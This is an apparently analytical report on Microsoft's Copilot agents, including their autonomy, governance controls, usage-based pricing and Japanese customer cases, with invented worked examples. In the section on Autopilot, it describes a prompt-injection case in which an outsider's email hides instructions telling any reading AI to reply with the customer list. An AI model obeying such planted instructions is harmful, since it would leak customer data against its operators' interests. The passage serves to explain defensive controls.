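Microsoft sells agents with very different degrees of independence. An employee can make a simple one in Agent Builder, hand a longer task to Copilot Cowork, or leave recurring work to Microsoft Scout, which Microsoft renamed Autopilot in September 2026.

The monthly sales report at an imaginary machinery maker shows the differences. The branches enter their sales in a shared spreadsheet. A clerk at head office compares the figures with the budget, writes two pages of explanation and emails the report to the directors. This month the Osaka branch entered 480 million yen. It then emailed the clerk that a customer had cancelled a 12 million yen order, but nobody corrected the spreadsheet to 468 million.

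### An agent made in Agent Builder

An Agent Builder agent consists of written instructions for Copilot and, usually, selected documents for it to draw on. ASCII.jp's *自分だけのAIエージェントををサクッっと作る！ Microsoft 365 Copilot「Agent Builder」の使い方を解説* (2026), a guide sponsored by the IT reseller Softcreate, shows a Softcreate consultant building one. The consultant opens Copilot in a web browser, names and describes the agent, types the instructions in ordinary Japanese and clicks "create". The next step is to test the agent with real enquiries and reword the instructions until the answers are good enough.

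Softcreate's agent helps salespeople who have had a vague first conversation with a customer. In a single reply, it turns their notes into a summary of the conversation, a proposal outline and a memo for colleagues. Its instructions require it to separate facts from guesses and end with one suggested next step. They also forbid snap yes-or-no answers and definite statements about prices, because the salesperson is supposed to make the decisions.

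For the sales report, the clerk would describe the usual format and add the budget and a few old reports as sources. Each month the clerk would give the agent the spreadsheet and get back a draft. One setting lets an agent search the whole web, and another restricts it to the chosen sources. Administrators can also connect an agent to business systems. Microsoft said in July that S&P Global had used such connectors for an agent that gives its customers commodities research inside Teams.

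If the clerk has restricted the agent to the chosen sources, it can't read the email about the cancelled order, so its draft gives the wrong figure for Osaka, 480 million. The restriction that keeps stray web pages out of the report also keeps out the correction. The clerk has read the email and might well catch the mistake, but an out-of-date source is harder to spot. If nobody replaces last year's budget, every report will compare sales with the wrong targets.

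The ordinary Copilot licence covers these agents, so an employee can usually make one without asking for money, although administrators can block the tool. In its July figures, Microsoft counted an agent as active if someone used it on at least one day, or it completed at least one run by itself, within 28 days.

### Copilot Cowork

With Cowork, a clerk describes the result and the software works out the steps. The request might be for a sales report, a comparison with the budget, five slides and a covering email. Microsoft's examples of finished results include a customer briefing and the documents for a financial close (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app*).

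Cowork combines an AI model with software that lets the model plan the work, carry it out, and test and correct the result. It runs on Microsoft's servers, so the task continues after the user closes the laptop. It uses Work IQ to search the customer's mail, meetings and files for relevant material.

For the sales report, Cowork might first find the spreadsheet, the budget and last month's report, then search the mail for messages about the figures. That search could find the Osaka email that the simpler agent missed, and Cowork would then have to choose between 480 and 468 million. It would calculate the differences, write the documents and check that their totals agree. The clerk might learn about the choice only from a line in the finished report, if at all.

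An error also becomes more likely as the number of steps grows. If Cowork gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability qⁿ. With 20 steps and q = 98 percent, that is about 67 percent. If testing catches and fixes half of the errors, q rises to 99 percent and the chance of an error-free report rises to about 82 percent.

The numbers are invented, and real errors are not independent. If Cowork opens an old copy of the spreadsheet, everything it calculates from that copy will be wrong. Checking that the totals agree will not reveal the error, because the report, slides and email will all contain the same wrong total.

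Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) describes how early customers used Cowork, mostly for large searches and comparisons. One team compared nearly 4,000 files from two versions of a product. A sales manager got a ranked list of at-risk deals and the lapsed follow-up on each, which took a morning instead of a week. The examples suggest that Cowork can save a lot of time, but Microsoft published no error rates with them.

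Microsoft announced Cowork in March 2026, according to ITPro's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*. It began testing the product in Frontier, its early-access programme, on 30 March and released it to all Microsoft 365 Copilot customers on 16 June. In November, Microsoft put Cowork and Copilot's chat assistant on one start page called Home. A function called Auto chooses a model for each request and may suggest moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork, according to Spataro (2026) in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*. A clerk who asks the chat assistant for a sales report could become an agent user by accepting that suggestion, which will make it even harder to count chat users and agent users separately.

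### From Scout to Autopilot

Scout can start work without a new request each time. Microsoft (2026) introduced it on 2 June as the first of its "Autopilots", a category of always-on agents, and renamed it Autopilot in September. Constantin (2026) explained in *'A new OS for work'* that the user names the agent, assigns it a role and tells it what to achieve. The agent works on cloud servers, where it keeps a separate memory and workspace, and colleagues can mention it in Teams or Outlook as they would a person.

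The clerk would set the goal once: a sales report to the directors by the fifth working day of each month. After that, the agent's input is whatever it has permission to read. Autopilot can watch channels, follow up on threads and run recurring work, according to *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026). It might pick up the Osaka branch's correction on the day it arrives, ask the branch to confirm it and reserve time in the clerk's calendar for a review. If the company allows it, the agent could also send the finished report. Its output would include messages and calendar entries as well as documents.

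Someone using Agent Builder or Cowork asks for the report and waits for it, but Autopilot may send it while the clerk is on holiday. If the agent misreads cancelled orders once, it can repeat the mistake every month until a director asks why the sales figures don't match the accounts.

The agent may also read messages from people who want to misuse it. Alongside Cyber Pulse, Microsoft reported that its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, had shown that manipulated inputs and unclear tasks can misdirect agents. For example, an outsider could email the sales department with hidden instructions for any AI reading the message to reply with the customer list. The Agent Builder agent would never read that email, and if it did, it could only produce a strange draft, but an agent with permission to send mail could send the list.

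Very few companies could have used Scout in daily work when Microsoft Japan published the 87 percent figure. The June release was experimental, and customers had to join Frontier, set device policies and formally opt in. Each user also needed a licence for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. Autopilot began to reach Frontier customers only on 17 November, during Microsoft's Ignite conference. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in that week's announcements, and Autopilot was not among the 76 that were generally available.

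### Which of the three pass a strict test

Marketing Planner counted software as an agent only if it could check, decide and act in an unbroken sequence. The clerk's Agent Builder agent does not meet this definition, because it writes a draft and the clerk does the rest. Autopilot does if it can question the Osaka branch or send the report without asking first.

Cowork is a borderline case. It passes the test if it finds the email, chooses the lower figure and files the corrected report, but it is closer to the invoice function in Word if it returns the report for the clerk to approve.

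The result therefore depends on both the product a company buys and the permissions it grants. A company that requires a person to approve every action might have no agents under the strict definition, even if it uses the same software as a company that has dozens.

### A register and an identity for each agent

A company has to know which agents it has before it can control them. Microsoft's Agent 365 keeps a list of them. Microsoft first presented the product in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2026) and released it to commercial customers on 1 May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). It costs 15 dollars per user per month, or is included in the larger Microsoft 365 E7 package. Each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents needs one licence, regardless of how many agents they have.

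For agents on other makers' platforms, the register records where each one was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. Agents that employees install on their own computers are harder to find. In May, Microsoft gave Frontier customers a way to detect OpenClaw, a free open-source personal agent, on Windows computers and to block the common ways of running it. A month later it released Scout, which was built on OpenClaw but came with identity and access controls that a copy of OpenClaw downloaded by an employee would normally lack.

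An agent can act for the company in two ways. With delegated access, it works on behalf of an employee and uses that person's permissions, so it can reach whatever the employee can. With its own access, it has a separate account in Entra, Microsoft's directory of users. A separate account makes it easier to tell who did what, and it lets the security team cut off an agent that does something it shouldn't without interrupting the employee's work.

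Microsoft announced in November that agents from other makers, including Salesforce, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would also get Entra identities. It expected to complete the change in December. Until then, a company with agents on several platforms may have good control over some and very little over others.

### Limits on data and records of actions

Microsoft wrote that Scout can reach only resources and destinations the customer has approved. Before Scout sends or writes anything, Purview applies the company's data protection rules, such as a ban on sending confidential files outside the company. The company could let the sales report agent read one folder and email only the directors. The hidden-text trick would then fail at the last step, even if the agent tried to follow the instruction. Agent 365 can also restrict some agents to approved websites and filter the files they move.

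These protections depend on how carefully the company has organised its data. Suppose somebody saved a list of salaries in a folder open to all staff and forgot to mark it confidential. Employees may go years without noticing it, but an agent searching for personnel costs could find it in seconds. Microsoft also introduced the protections in stages. When it released Cowork in June, sensitivity labels and an audit log were ready, but rules to prevent data loss were still "coming soon".

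Microsoft says that on supported platforms, Agent 365 records what someone asked an agent to do, what it did, which models, tools or other agents it called, and whether it succeeded. If the directors ask why the Osaka figure was too high, the IT department may be able to use these records to trace the calls that led to it.

"Succeeded" probably means only that the run ended without a technical error. A run could be marked "Succeeded" even if its report wrongly gives 480 million for Osaka. Somebody who knows the business has to compare a sample of reports with the original figures to find such mistakes before the directors do.

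### Human approval and unused agents

A company can require a person to approve sensitive actions before Scout takes them, but it has to decide which actions are sensitive. For the sales report, it would make sense to let the agent read files and do calculations freely, but require approval before it emails anyone outside the company. If the clerk had to approve every file the agent opened, checking would take almost as long as writing the report, and a person who gets fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

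Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft executive, said that the autonomy and flexibility that make a long-running agent amazing also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin", Constantin reported.

A less dramatic risk is that the clerk may change jobs and leave behind an agent that still has access to the sales folder. Administrators can revoke an agent's access with Agent 365, and in November Microsoft added a preview of a continuously updated view of each agent's risks. In May, the register could list agents on Amazon's and Google's platforms, but administrators could not yet use it to start, stop or delete them.

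An agent can be inactive under Microsoft's 28-day rule and still be needed. The sales report agent, for example, runs on 1 October and again on 1 November, so it has no run in the 28 days from 4 to 31 October. An automatic clean-up on 31 October would delete it the day before the company needed it. Asking the owner first would be safer, but that works only if the register lists a current owner for every agent.

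### The Cyber Pulse figures

Cyber Pulse, Microsoft's security report from early 2026, found that only 47 percent of organizations had dedicated security controls for generative AI. Twenty-nine percent of employees reported using AI agents at work without their employer's approval.

Telemetry can't show whether a company has dedicated controls, so the 47 percent very probably comes from Cyber Pulse's other source, the 2025 survey of 1,725 data security leaders. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points. How the leaders understood "dedicated" is a bigger uncertainty. One might have said yes because of a rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot, which doesn't limit an agent with its own account. Another might have said no because the company's ordinary rules for accounts and files already cover AI.

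The 29 percent figure is harder to trace because it is a share of employees, while the only survey Microsoft named questioned security leaders. They may have answered for themselves or estimated what their staff do, or the figure may come from a different survey. It is decent evidence that the practice is common, but too uncertain to use in calculations.

Microsoft set the 47 percent figure beside its finding that more than 80 percent of the Fortune 500 use agents. The two figures cover different groups, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of large companies that use agents without protection. Neither figure is specific to Japan, and the survey predates the general release of Agent 365. Microsoft also sells products meant to close the gap, so it had a reason to present the gap as wide.

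### How usage-based charges arise

According to Quickenden (2026), in *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*, the Microsoft 365 Copilot licence costs 30 dollars per user per month. It includes the chat assistant, Copilot in the office programs and agents made in Agent Builder. Cowork requires this licence, and Microsoft also charges for each task in units called Copilot Credits. A credit costs one cent, or less if the customer commits to a volume in advance.

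Microsoft calculates the price of a Cowork task from model use, context retrieval, tool calls and runtime. For the sales report, the model reads and writes text, Work IQ searches the mail, and tools open the spreadsheet and make the slides. The longer all this takes, the more it costs. A vague request will often cost more than a precise one, because it leads to more searching and more attempts.

To help customers budget, Microsoft classes tasks as light, medium or heavy. A light task uses a few sources and produces at most one output, while a heavy one gathers material widely and produces many. The sales report with slides and a covering email would be at least medium. For each group of users and type of task, the customer multiplies the number of users by the number of tasks per user and the price per task, then adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for one member of a sales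 department, with invented amounts.

| Type of task | Tasks per month | Credits per task | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | 50 | $10 |
| Medium | 6 | 200 | $12 |
| Heavy | 1 | 1,000 | $10 |
| Total | 27 | | $32 |

In a department of 200 people, Cowork would cost 6,400 dollars a month, slightly more than the 6,000 dollars for the licences. Each person's one heavy task makes up less than 4 percent of their tasks but 31 percent of the Cowork cost. If everyone ran four heavy tasks instead of one, the Cowork bill would nearly double, even though the number of tasks would rise by only a ninth.

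Autopilot is also billed by usage, and because it can start work by itself, the number of requests is a poor guide to its cost. If it checked a sales channel every hour and used 20 credits each time, the checks alone would cost 144 dollars in a 30-day month. Since 16 June, customers have also paid credits to use Work IQ in agents they build themselves, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

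Microsoft has claimed that Cowork is 30 to 40 percent cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Cowork connected to Microsoft 365. Its own staff ran the comparison, with 125 test runs on 12 tasks, and calculated Claude Cowork's cost from public prices. Both products used the same model in the test, so any saving must have come from something else, such as more efficient searching or different pricing. In July, however, Microsoft described the test as a comparison with "a single model option", which suggested that the saving came from a choice of models.

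Cowork is off until an administrator turns it on, and the administrator can limit spending for the whole organization, a group or one person. Customers who had tried it in Frontier had to switch on billing or lose access on 1 July, according to itelio's *(Updated) Copilot Cowork generally available today* (2026). Since 2 November, however, Copilot Business licences for small and medium-sized businesses have come with usage-based billing switched on for eligible services, so an owner who wants to avoid extra charges has to change the setting.

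Chris Regan, who runs a Microsoft reseller in New Jersey, told Millward that most of his customers still stayed within what their licences include. He sets quotas for those who use agents for more advanced work. Some of the heaviest users were people he had not expected, and they were already asking for a higher quota a week into the month.

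## What named companies do with agents

Microsoft Japan's July post gave examples of agents used by its customers and in its own offices. Cloud Watch's summary of the post does not name the customers or describe the tasks, but Microsoft Japan presented two customers in some detail at other events in 2026. BIPROGY, an IT services company formerly called Nihon Unisys, featured in the keynote of a partner event on 8 April. The drug maker Santen spoke at a press briefing on 13 November. Marketing Planner's study of the TOPIX 100 found agents in daily work at six companies, including Ajinomoto and Panasonic Holdings.

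Ajinomoto and Panasonic Holdings are long-standing members of the Nikkei 225. Santen and BIPROGY have historically been outside the index, so they probably don't count toward the 87 percent. Their agents are still a fair guide to what Microsoft Japan considers good use, since it chose to feature both companies on stage.

### Santen's 4,000 agents

Santen makes eye medicines, mostly prescription drugs, and sells them in more than 60 countries. Its sales representatives visit doctors. In Microsoft's *【対談 参天製薬×日本マイクロソフト】マイクロソフトの生成 AI 技術が貢献する製薬 DX の未来* (2025), a conversation between the two companies, Santen's head of digital innovation said the representatives used to get to know each doctor and plan their approach partly by feel. She wanted them to keep doing that but also to use data on what matters to each doctor.

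In April 2024 Santen opened the free version of Copilot to all staff and began a trial of the paid one. At the time, according to its chief digital and information officer, Santen's own chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's Azure platform, gave better answers than Copilot. Santen turned that chatbot into a service called Santen AI Chat. He dated the service to December 2024, while IT Leaders dated it to the beginning of that year. Copilot then improved, more staff found it useful, and Santen introduced it across the company in October 2025. This account appeared on Microsoft's own blog, and it is more believable than most success stories because customers rarely criticise a product on the supplier's blog.

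Santen then let its business departments make their own agents, with support from the IT department. The head of digital innovation told the November briefing that IT departments usually write a manual, define the uses of a new system and hand it over. She argued that generative AI changes too quickly for this and that all employees have to learn, try things and share what they find. Santen organised the work around "ambassadors", who lead the use of AI in their departments.

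Santen showed the press an agent that helps sales representatives rehearse conversations with doctors. Representatives usually practise with a manager or colleague, who has to find the time and may go easy on a friend. The agent can play the doctor as often as the representative likes. The representative still decides what to tell the real doctor, and the visit itself doesn't have to change. To learn whether the rehearsals help, Santen would have to compare representatives who practised with the agent against similar ones who didn't, ideally on something doctors notice, such as how well representatives answer their questions.

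Santen's figure of more than 4,000 counts every agent that staff have created, so the number in regular use could be far lower. The company has roughly 4,000 employees worldwide, or about one agent per employee. With spreadsheets and other homemade tools, a few tend to become indispensable while most serve one person for a while, and the same is probably true of homemade agents. A count of agents that at least five people used in the past month would be much more informative, even if it came to only 200.

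IT Leaders also credits Santen's approach with saving 61 minutes a day and reducing spending on outside contractors. The 61 minutes is probably an average per user, which would be about 13 percent of an eight-hour day. The figure probably comes from staff estimates, because usage logs don't record how long the work would have taken without the software. The time saved can't be credited to agents alone, because Santen's staff also use two chat services.

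If all 4,000 employees saved 61 minutes a day, the total would equal the work of about 500 full-time staff. A saving that large should lead to more output, less overtime or fewer new hires. It may not if people save the time five minutes at a time and use it for minor improvements, such as to their slides. The reduction in contractor spending may be stronger evidence than the claimed time saving, because Santen can compare invoices from before and after.

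Santen has bigger plans for research. In December 2025, its product manager for generative AI said that chemists might once have made tens of thousands of compounds to find one promising drug candidate. He had high hopes for Microsoft Discovery, a platform on which agents help with research and development.

### BIPROGY's copy checker

In December 2025, BIPROGY opened a shared environment for running agents to its whole group, so that business departments as well as the IT department could build them in Copilot Studio. PR Times' *BIPROGY's Internal AI Use Case Featured at Microsoft AI Tour* (2026) gives the company's account of three agents. One checks promotional texts for inconsistent spelling and exaggerated wording, suggests corrections and can write FAQs. Another reviews documents employees submit for internal approval and suggests improvements. The third guides employees through setting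 up a new PC, so that they can solve more problems without asking for help.

The copy checker has the most specific result. BIPROGY says it cut the time needed to prepare a text by about 50 percent, and that work which used to take about a month now takes one to two weeks. These figures don't quite agree, since going from a month to two weeks is a cut of about 53 percent, and to one week, 77 percent. Either BIPROGY rounded cautiously or the first figure and the second measure different things, the hours people work on a text and the days until it is ready.

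An agent can shorten the time a project takes far more than it reduces the work. Suppose a brochure takes 12 hours to write and 4 hours to proofread, but is finished only after four weeks, two of which are spent waiting for the proofreader. If an agent proofreads it in minutes, the brochure is ready in two weeks, 50 percent sooner. If the writer needs an hour to go through the agent's suggestions, the labour falls from 16 hours to 13, or by 19 percent. Both figures are useful, but only the reduction in labour can be used to estimate the effect on cost.

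At BIPROGY, an agent checks grammar and phrasing, while people still decide what a text should say. This probably moves some work from reviewers to writers, who now see the corrections first. The PC agent similarly shifts work from the help desk to employees, who solve the problems themselves. Measuring the savings only at the help desk would leave out the time those employees spend.

The approval agent is the most relevant to redesign. An employee who submits a better document will probably wait less for an answer and have less to redo. But a purchase that needed approval from five managers still needs all five. BIPROGY could save more by asking whether two would be enough, which is outside the agent's job of improving the document.

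Like Santen, BIPROGY has ambassadors in its departments, and it holds short talks where employees present their ideas. It has also set up a central team, the AI Center of Excellence, to set standards and control what the departments make. BIPROGY measured its own results and has a commercial reason to publicise them, because it sells Microsoft 365 services. The release ends by offering the company's experience to customers.

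### Expense claims at Ajinomoto

At the separate company that handles accounting for the food group Ajinomoto, AI checks each expense claim and decides whether to approve it or send it back, 久遠 reports. At most companies, a person compares the receipts with the claim, checks the claim against rules such as the maximum price of a hotel room, and decides whether to pay.

Letting an agent decide claims changes the process more than any of BIPROGY's three agents does. A routine claim can go from the employee to payment without anyone in accounting reading it, though people still have to write the rules and presumably handle unusual claims and complaints.

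Expense claims are a sensible place to try this. The rules are already in writing, the amounts are mostly small, and the company can recover a wrong payment from the next salary. However, while employees will complain if a valid claim is returned, they may well keep quiet if an excessive one is approved.

In an invented example, the AI handles 10,000 claims a month, of which 300 break the rules. It catches 90 percent of those 300 and wrongly returns 2 percent of the valid claims.

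| | Valid claims | Claims that break the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI approves | 9,506 | 30 | 9,536 |
| AI returns | 194 | 270 | 464 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

Four in ten returned claims would be valid, which would annoy employees. If each takes its owner ten minutes to deal with, the total is about 32 hours a month. If checking a claim by hand takes three minutes, the AI saves the accounting staff 500 hours, so the group still saves far more time than it loses. But the accounting company saves the time while employees of other group companies do the extra work, so a figure measured only in accounting would somewhat overstate the group's saving.

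The 30 bad approvals are harder to find than the 194 wrong returns. If the accounting company checked 100 approved claims at random, it would have only about a 27 percent chance of finding a bad one. It would find more by checking claims that are large or close to a limit. Somebody has to do this checking, which wasn't needed when a person read every claim.

### Drawings and specifications at Panasonic Holdings

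久遠 writes that Panasonic Holdings uses AI to match items in technical drawings against the specifications. Without it, an engineer would compare the two documents line by line. If the specification called for a 10-millimetre hole and the drawing showed a 12-millimetre one, the engineer would have to notice the difference and then find out which document was right.

AI can more easily take over spotting a mismatch between a drawing and a specification than finding out which is correct. For example, a customer may have phoned last week to ask for a larger hole, which would make the drawing correct and the specification out of date. The two documents may also agree but both be wrong. An engineer probably still makes these judgments at Panasonic Holdings, although the company may have given the AI some power to decide.

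How much time the AI saves depends on whether engineers trust its matches. If a drawing has 200 items and the AI flags 5, an engineer who checks only those 5 saves nearly all the comparison time, while one who rechecks all 200 saves none. Rechecking everything may still be the right choice. If the AI and the engineer each catch 90 percent of mismatches and make unrelated mistakes, together they catch 99 percent. The actual gain would be smaller because some mismatches are hard for both, but catching an error before the factory makes the part can be worth much more than the hours spent rechecking.

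A percentage cut in working time would not measure this benefit. The number of errors that reach the factory would be a better measure, though companies have little reason to publish how many used to.

### A new tool or a changed process

An agent changes a process when a step disappears, moves to somebody else or no longer needs a person's decision. If the same people still do the same steps in the same order, only faster, the agent is a tool. Ajinomoto is the clearest example of a changed process, and Santen's rehearsal agent is the clearest example of a tool. BIPROGY's copy checker is somewhere in between, depending on whether a reviewer still reads each text after the writer has corrected it.

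| Company and agent | Who acts on the AI's output | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santen, sales rehearsal | The sales representative | 61 minutes a day, for AI use as a whole | Santen, at a Microsoft Japan briefing |
| BIPROGY, copy checker | The writer | About 50% less time | BIPROGY, in a press release |
| Ajinomoto's accounting company, expense claims | The AI | None in 久遠 | Marketing Planner, from public documents |
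| Panasonic Holdings, drawings | Probably an engineer | None in 久遠 | Marketing Planner, from public documents |

If redesign is the key to results, the companies that changed a process should have the best results. The four cases aren't enough to confirm this, because only the two companies that mainly gave staff tools have figures. Ajinomoto may have saved more than either, but 久遠's article gives no figure for it.

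Santen and BIPROGY have both reorganised how AI spreads through the company, using ambassadors, training and a new division of labour between IT and other departments. This is different from changing the steps of the work itself, which matters more if employees increasingly delegate whole processes and projects to agents, as Microsoft's *The New Benchmark for AI Progress* (2026) reports. A company could call either change "redesign", which makes the word easy to agree with. Appointing ambassadors is also much easier than changing a process, because nobody has to give up the right to approve anything.

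A company may well need to do both, and it isn't obvious which should come first. Santen's staff could use their homemade agents to find out which steps waste time, and the company could then change those processes properly. Or the agents could make a bad process just tolerable enough that nobody fixes it. BIPROGY's approval agent could have either effect.

### Why the median published saving is 70 percent

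In the TOPIX 100 study, the median cut in work was 70 percent, but that figure covers all kinds of AI. Only six of the companies had agents in production, so most of the savings probably came from other software.

Only 21 of the 577 projects came with such a figure, and 17 of those figures were 50 percent or more. Because companies choose what to publish, the median is not a fair estimate for the other projects, as it roughly would be if the 21 had been picked at random. A few dozen good projects are enough to produce a median of 70 percent. The next table illustrates this with an invented set of 600 projects, most of which save very little.

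| Cut in work | Projects | Projects with a published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 2 |
| 40% | 180 | 2 |
| 70% | 60 | 17 |
| Total | 600 | 21 |

The 21 published figures have a median of 70 percent, and 17 of them are above 50 percent, just as in the study. Yet the median of all 600 projects is 10 percent and the average is 25 percent. This gap arises without anyone lying or making a mistake, because companies publish 28 percent of their best projects and about half a percent of their weakest.

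The true distribution could be much better than the one in the table, which shows only that the published median is compatible with a typical saving as low as 10 percent. Many of the other projects may have gone well without anyone measuring them, and in November 2026 some were still trials or plans with nothing to measure.

Microsoft Japan's contest for customers, the Microsoft 365 Copilot Cup, shows how the selection can happen. At the second contest, on 20 November 2025, ten organisations presented their work with Copilot, according to ASCII.jp's *テーマは Copilot で営業変革！ 「第2回 Microsoft 365 Copilot Cup」レポート* (2026), a sponsored article by Softcreate, one of the contestants. The judges scored practicality, originality, future potential, impact in numbers, spread within the organisation, and persuasiveness. These criteria are reasonable for a contest meant to give other companies ideas, and 865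 people registered to watch online. But a team that carefully measured a modest result would lose to one that presented a large result well, and other companies hear about the winners.

Even an accurate figure of 70 percent usually describes one task, so the total time saved depends on how much of the person's working time that task takes up. A 70 percent cut in a report that takes two hours of a 40-hour week saves 3.5 percent of the week. To save 61 minutes a day, as Santen reports, AI would have to cut 87 minutes of daily work by 70 percent. That is believable for an office job with a lot of email and meetings, but much less so for someone who spends the day visiting doctors.

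Few companies time a task before they automate it, so they rely on someone's memory of how long it used to take, and people who like the new software tend to remember it taking a long time. Companies also sensibly start with the tasks that seem most promising, so the next twenty will probably save less. The time spent checking the AI's work is often counted in another department's hours, as it could be with the expense claims.

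Surveys that don't depend on companies choosing their best stories report more modest results. PwC Japan's *生成AIに関する実態調査2025 春 5カ国比較* (2025), which covered managers at large companies, found that few companies saw better effects than they expected, and more companies than before saw worse. PwC Japan's *生成AIに関する実態調査2026 春 6カ国比較* (2026) found that use was spreading but companies still had trouble turning it into results. All the managers in the later survey had some involvement in introducing generative AI, so they had a reason to view it favorably. PwC Japan also sells advice to companies that are disappointed with their results, so unlike Microsoft, it has an interest in reporting disappointment.

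PwC Japan's findings and the 70 percent figure can both be true, because the findings concern expectations and the figure concerns hours. An accounting department may do its expense checks in a third of the time while its managers, who had expected AI to change the whole business, report that it has fallen short.

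## Microsoft's argument for redesigning the organization

Microsoft says some managers find AI disappointing, even though it saves hours, because their companies gave staff new tools without changing the organization around them. Cloud Watch summarized the remedy in Microsoft Japan's July post as "redesign of the organization" but did not list the changes this would involve. Microsoft had already explained its reasons at length in May in its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), a study of working life based on a survey and usage data. There it argued that employees can now do more with AI than most organizations are "built to support".

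### The steps of the argument

An agent usually speeds up one task, such as drafting a proposal. The proposal then waits for a manager to read it, the legal department to ask a question and somebody to answer it. If most of the time is spent waiting, faster drafting barely changes when the customer gets the proposal. For a larger gain, the company has to change the process, including who approves what.

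Microsoft expects employees to spend more time deciding what they want from agents and reviewing the results, while leaders redesign processes around outcomes. It advises companies to decide who reviews the agents' performance and who may change the workflows they run. These decisions become more pressing as the number of agents grows. Active agents in Microsoft 365 increased 15-fold in the year to March 2026, although GeekWire's *Microsoft's new research finds an AI paradox holding companies back* notes that Microsoft did not disclose the starting number.

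Finally, companies have to change how they measure success. An employee whose bonus depends on this quarter's proposals has little reason to spend two weeks improving the way the company writes them. In Microsoft's survey, 65 percent of AI users feared falling behind if they didn't adapt quickly, yet 45 percent felt it was safer to focus on their current goals than to redesign their work. Only 13 percent said their employer rewarded them for reinventing work with AI even when the results fell short. This low figure may not be specific to AI, since few employers reward unsuccessful experiments of any kind and Microsoft gave no comparison with experiments that didn't involve AI.

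Microsoft makes the points about roles and measures directly. The point about waiting is mostly implicit in its advice to simplify processes before adding agents, but it is the easiest to put into numbers.

### A ten-day proposal

Suppose a process takes time T, and an agent makes a fraction f of it s times faster. The part the agent doesn't touch still takes T(1 − f), and the faster part takes Tf/s. The new length is

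T(1 − f + f/s).

A proposal might need two days of drafting and four sign-offs of two days each, or ten days in all. Drafting is a fifth of that time, so f is 0.2. If an agent makes drafting four times faster, the proposal takes 10 × (0.8 + 0.05) = 8.5 days. Even if the agent wrote the draft instantly, the customer would still wait eight days. If the company uses the agent that drafts four times faster and also halves the time for each sign-off, the total falls to 4.5 days.

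| Change | Drafting | Sign-offs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 days | 8 days | 10 days |
| Faster drafting | 0.5 days | 8 days | 8.5 days |
| Faster sign-offs | 2 days | 4 days | 6 days |
| Both | 0.5 days | 4 days | 4.5 days |

In this example, the company could save four of the 5.5 days by speeding up sign-offs, without buying any AI. The agent saves a day and a half whether or not sign-offs are faster, though that saving grows from 15 percent of a ten-day process to 25 percent of a six-day one.

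Agents and redesign depend on each other much more when faster drafting leads to more drafts. Suppose a manager can review ten proposals a week and the team writes eight. If the team writes 16 with an agent, the backlog grows by six a week. After ten weeks, 60 proposals are waiting, and a new one waits six weeks for review. Customers then wait far longer than before, because the company added the agent without changing the approvals.

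On the other hand, a company may care more about labour than about waiting. If each approver spends 15 minutes reading the proposal and it sits in a queue the rest of the time, the whole process takes 17 hours of work, with 16 spent drafting and one spent reading. Drafting four times faster cuts the total to five hours, a 71 percent reduction, even though the customer gets the proposal only 15 percent sooner. A company that mainly wants to cut costs could therefore be very happy with the agent without changing its approval process.

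Approvals also catch mistakes. If each of four approvers has a 50 percent chance of noticing a given mistake, independently of the others, about 6 percent of mistakes get past all four. With two approvers, 25 percent do. The company could instead keep all four and have them read the proposal at the same time, which would take two days rather than eight. This would save more time than the agent does, though the approvers might send back contradictory comments.

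### What Microsoft means by a Frontier Firm

Microsoft calls a company that has made this change a Frontier Firm. *Becoming a Frontier Firm* (2026), by Microsoft's IT organization, describes such a company as "AI-operated but human-led" and sets out three stages for becoming one. First, employees get an AI assistant. Next, agents join teams and do particular tasks at people's direction. Finally, people set the direction and agents run whole processes, checking in when they need to.

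A sales clerk who uses a chat assistant to bill a customer is in the first stage, and one who approves an invoice drafted by an agent is in the second. In the third, agents would send routine invoices, and the clerk would write the rules and handle disputed invoices. Microsoft's IT organization described its own progress as a three-year process, so a company that started using agents in 2026 might expect to be in one of the first two stages.

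These stages describe how a company works, not whether it performs better as a result. Microsoft wrote in the Work Trend Index that Frontier Firms are "pulling ahead fast". But in material for customers, Microsoft defined a Frontier Firm as one that combines human judgment with agents to "scale faster, work smarter, and unlock new value". A company that reorganised around agents and lost money would not meet that definition, so its failure would not count as evidence against redesign.

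The redesign argument is commercially convenient for Microsoft because, if a customer gets little from its agents, Microsoft can attribute this to the customer not changing enough rather than to the agents. To test the argument, someone would have to identify the redesigned companies by their structure before looking at their results. Those results could include quality, speed, revenue growth and cost, which HTE's *Frontier Company AI Transformation Story* (2026), a set of Microsoft slides, lists among the outcomes by which Frontier Firms measure their progress.

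### Microsoft's cloud supply chain

Microsoft's most detailed example of redesign is its own Cloud Supply Chain team, which presumably gets servers and other equipment to the company's data centers. In its July review, Microsoft called the team's approach "lean before agents". The team mapped six workflows from start to finish, simplified them and built a shared data set before it deployed more than 70 agents for planning, sourcing, fulfilment and logistics. Cycle time, the total time a process takes, fell by 75 percent in "selected workflows".

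For agents alone to cut a process to a quarter of its length, 1 − f + f/s has to equal 0.25. If the agents made their part of the work four times faster, f would have to be 1, so they would have to speed up everything, including the waiting. Even if the agents were instant, f would have to be 0.75. In a process that consists mostly of waiting for people, agents that only sped up tasks could not have achieved that reduction, so the simplification probably mattered a great deal.

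But the published result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from simplification and how much from the agents. If simplification halved the cycle time and the agents then halved what was left, the total reduction would be 75 percent. The total would be about the same if simplification cut the time by 70 percent and the agents cut the rest by 17 percent, in which case most of the reduction would come from simplification. Most of it would come from the agents if simplification cut the time by 10 percent and the agents cut the rest by 72 percent, which also gives a total of about 75 percent.

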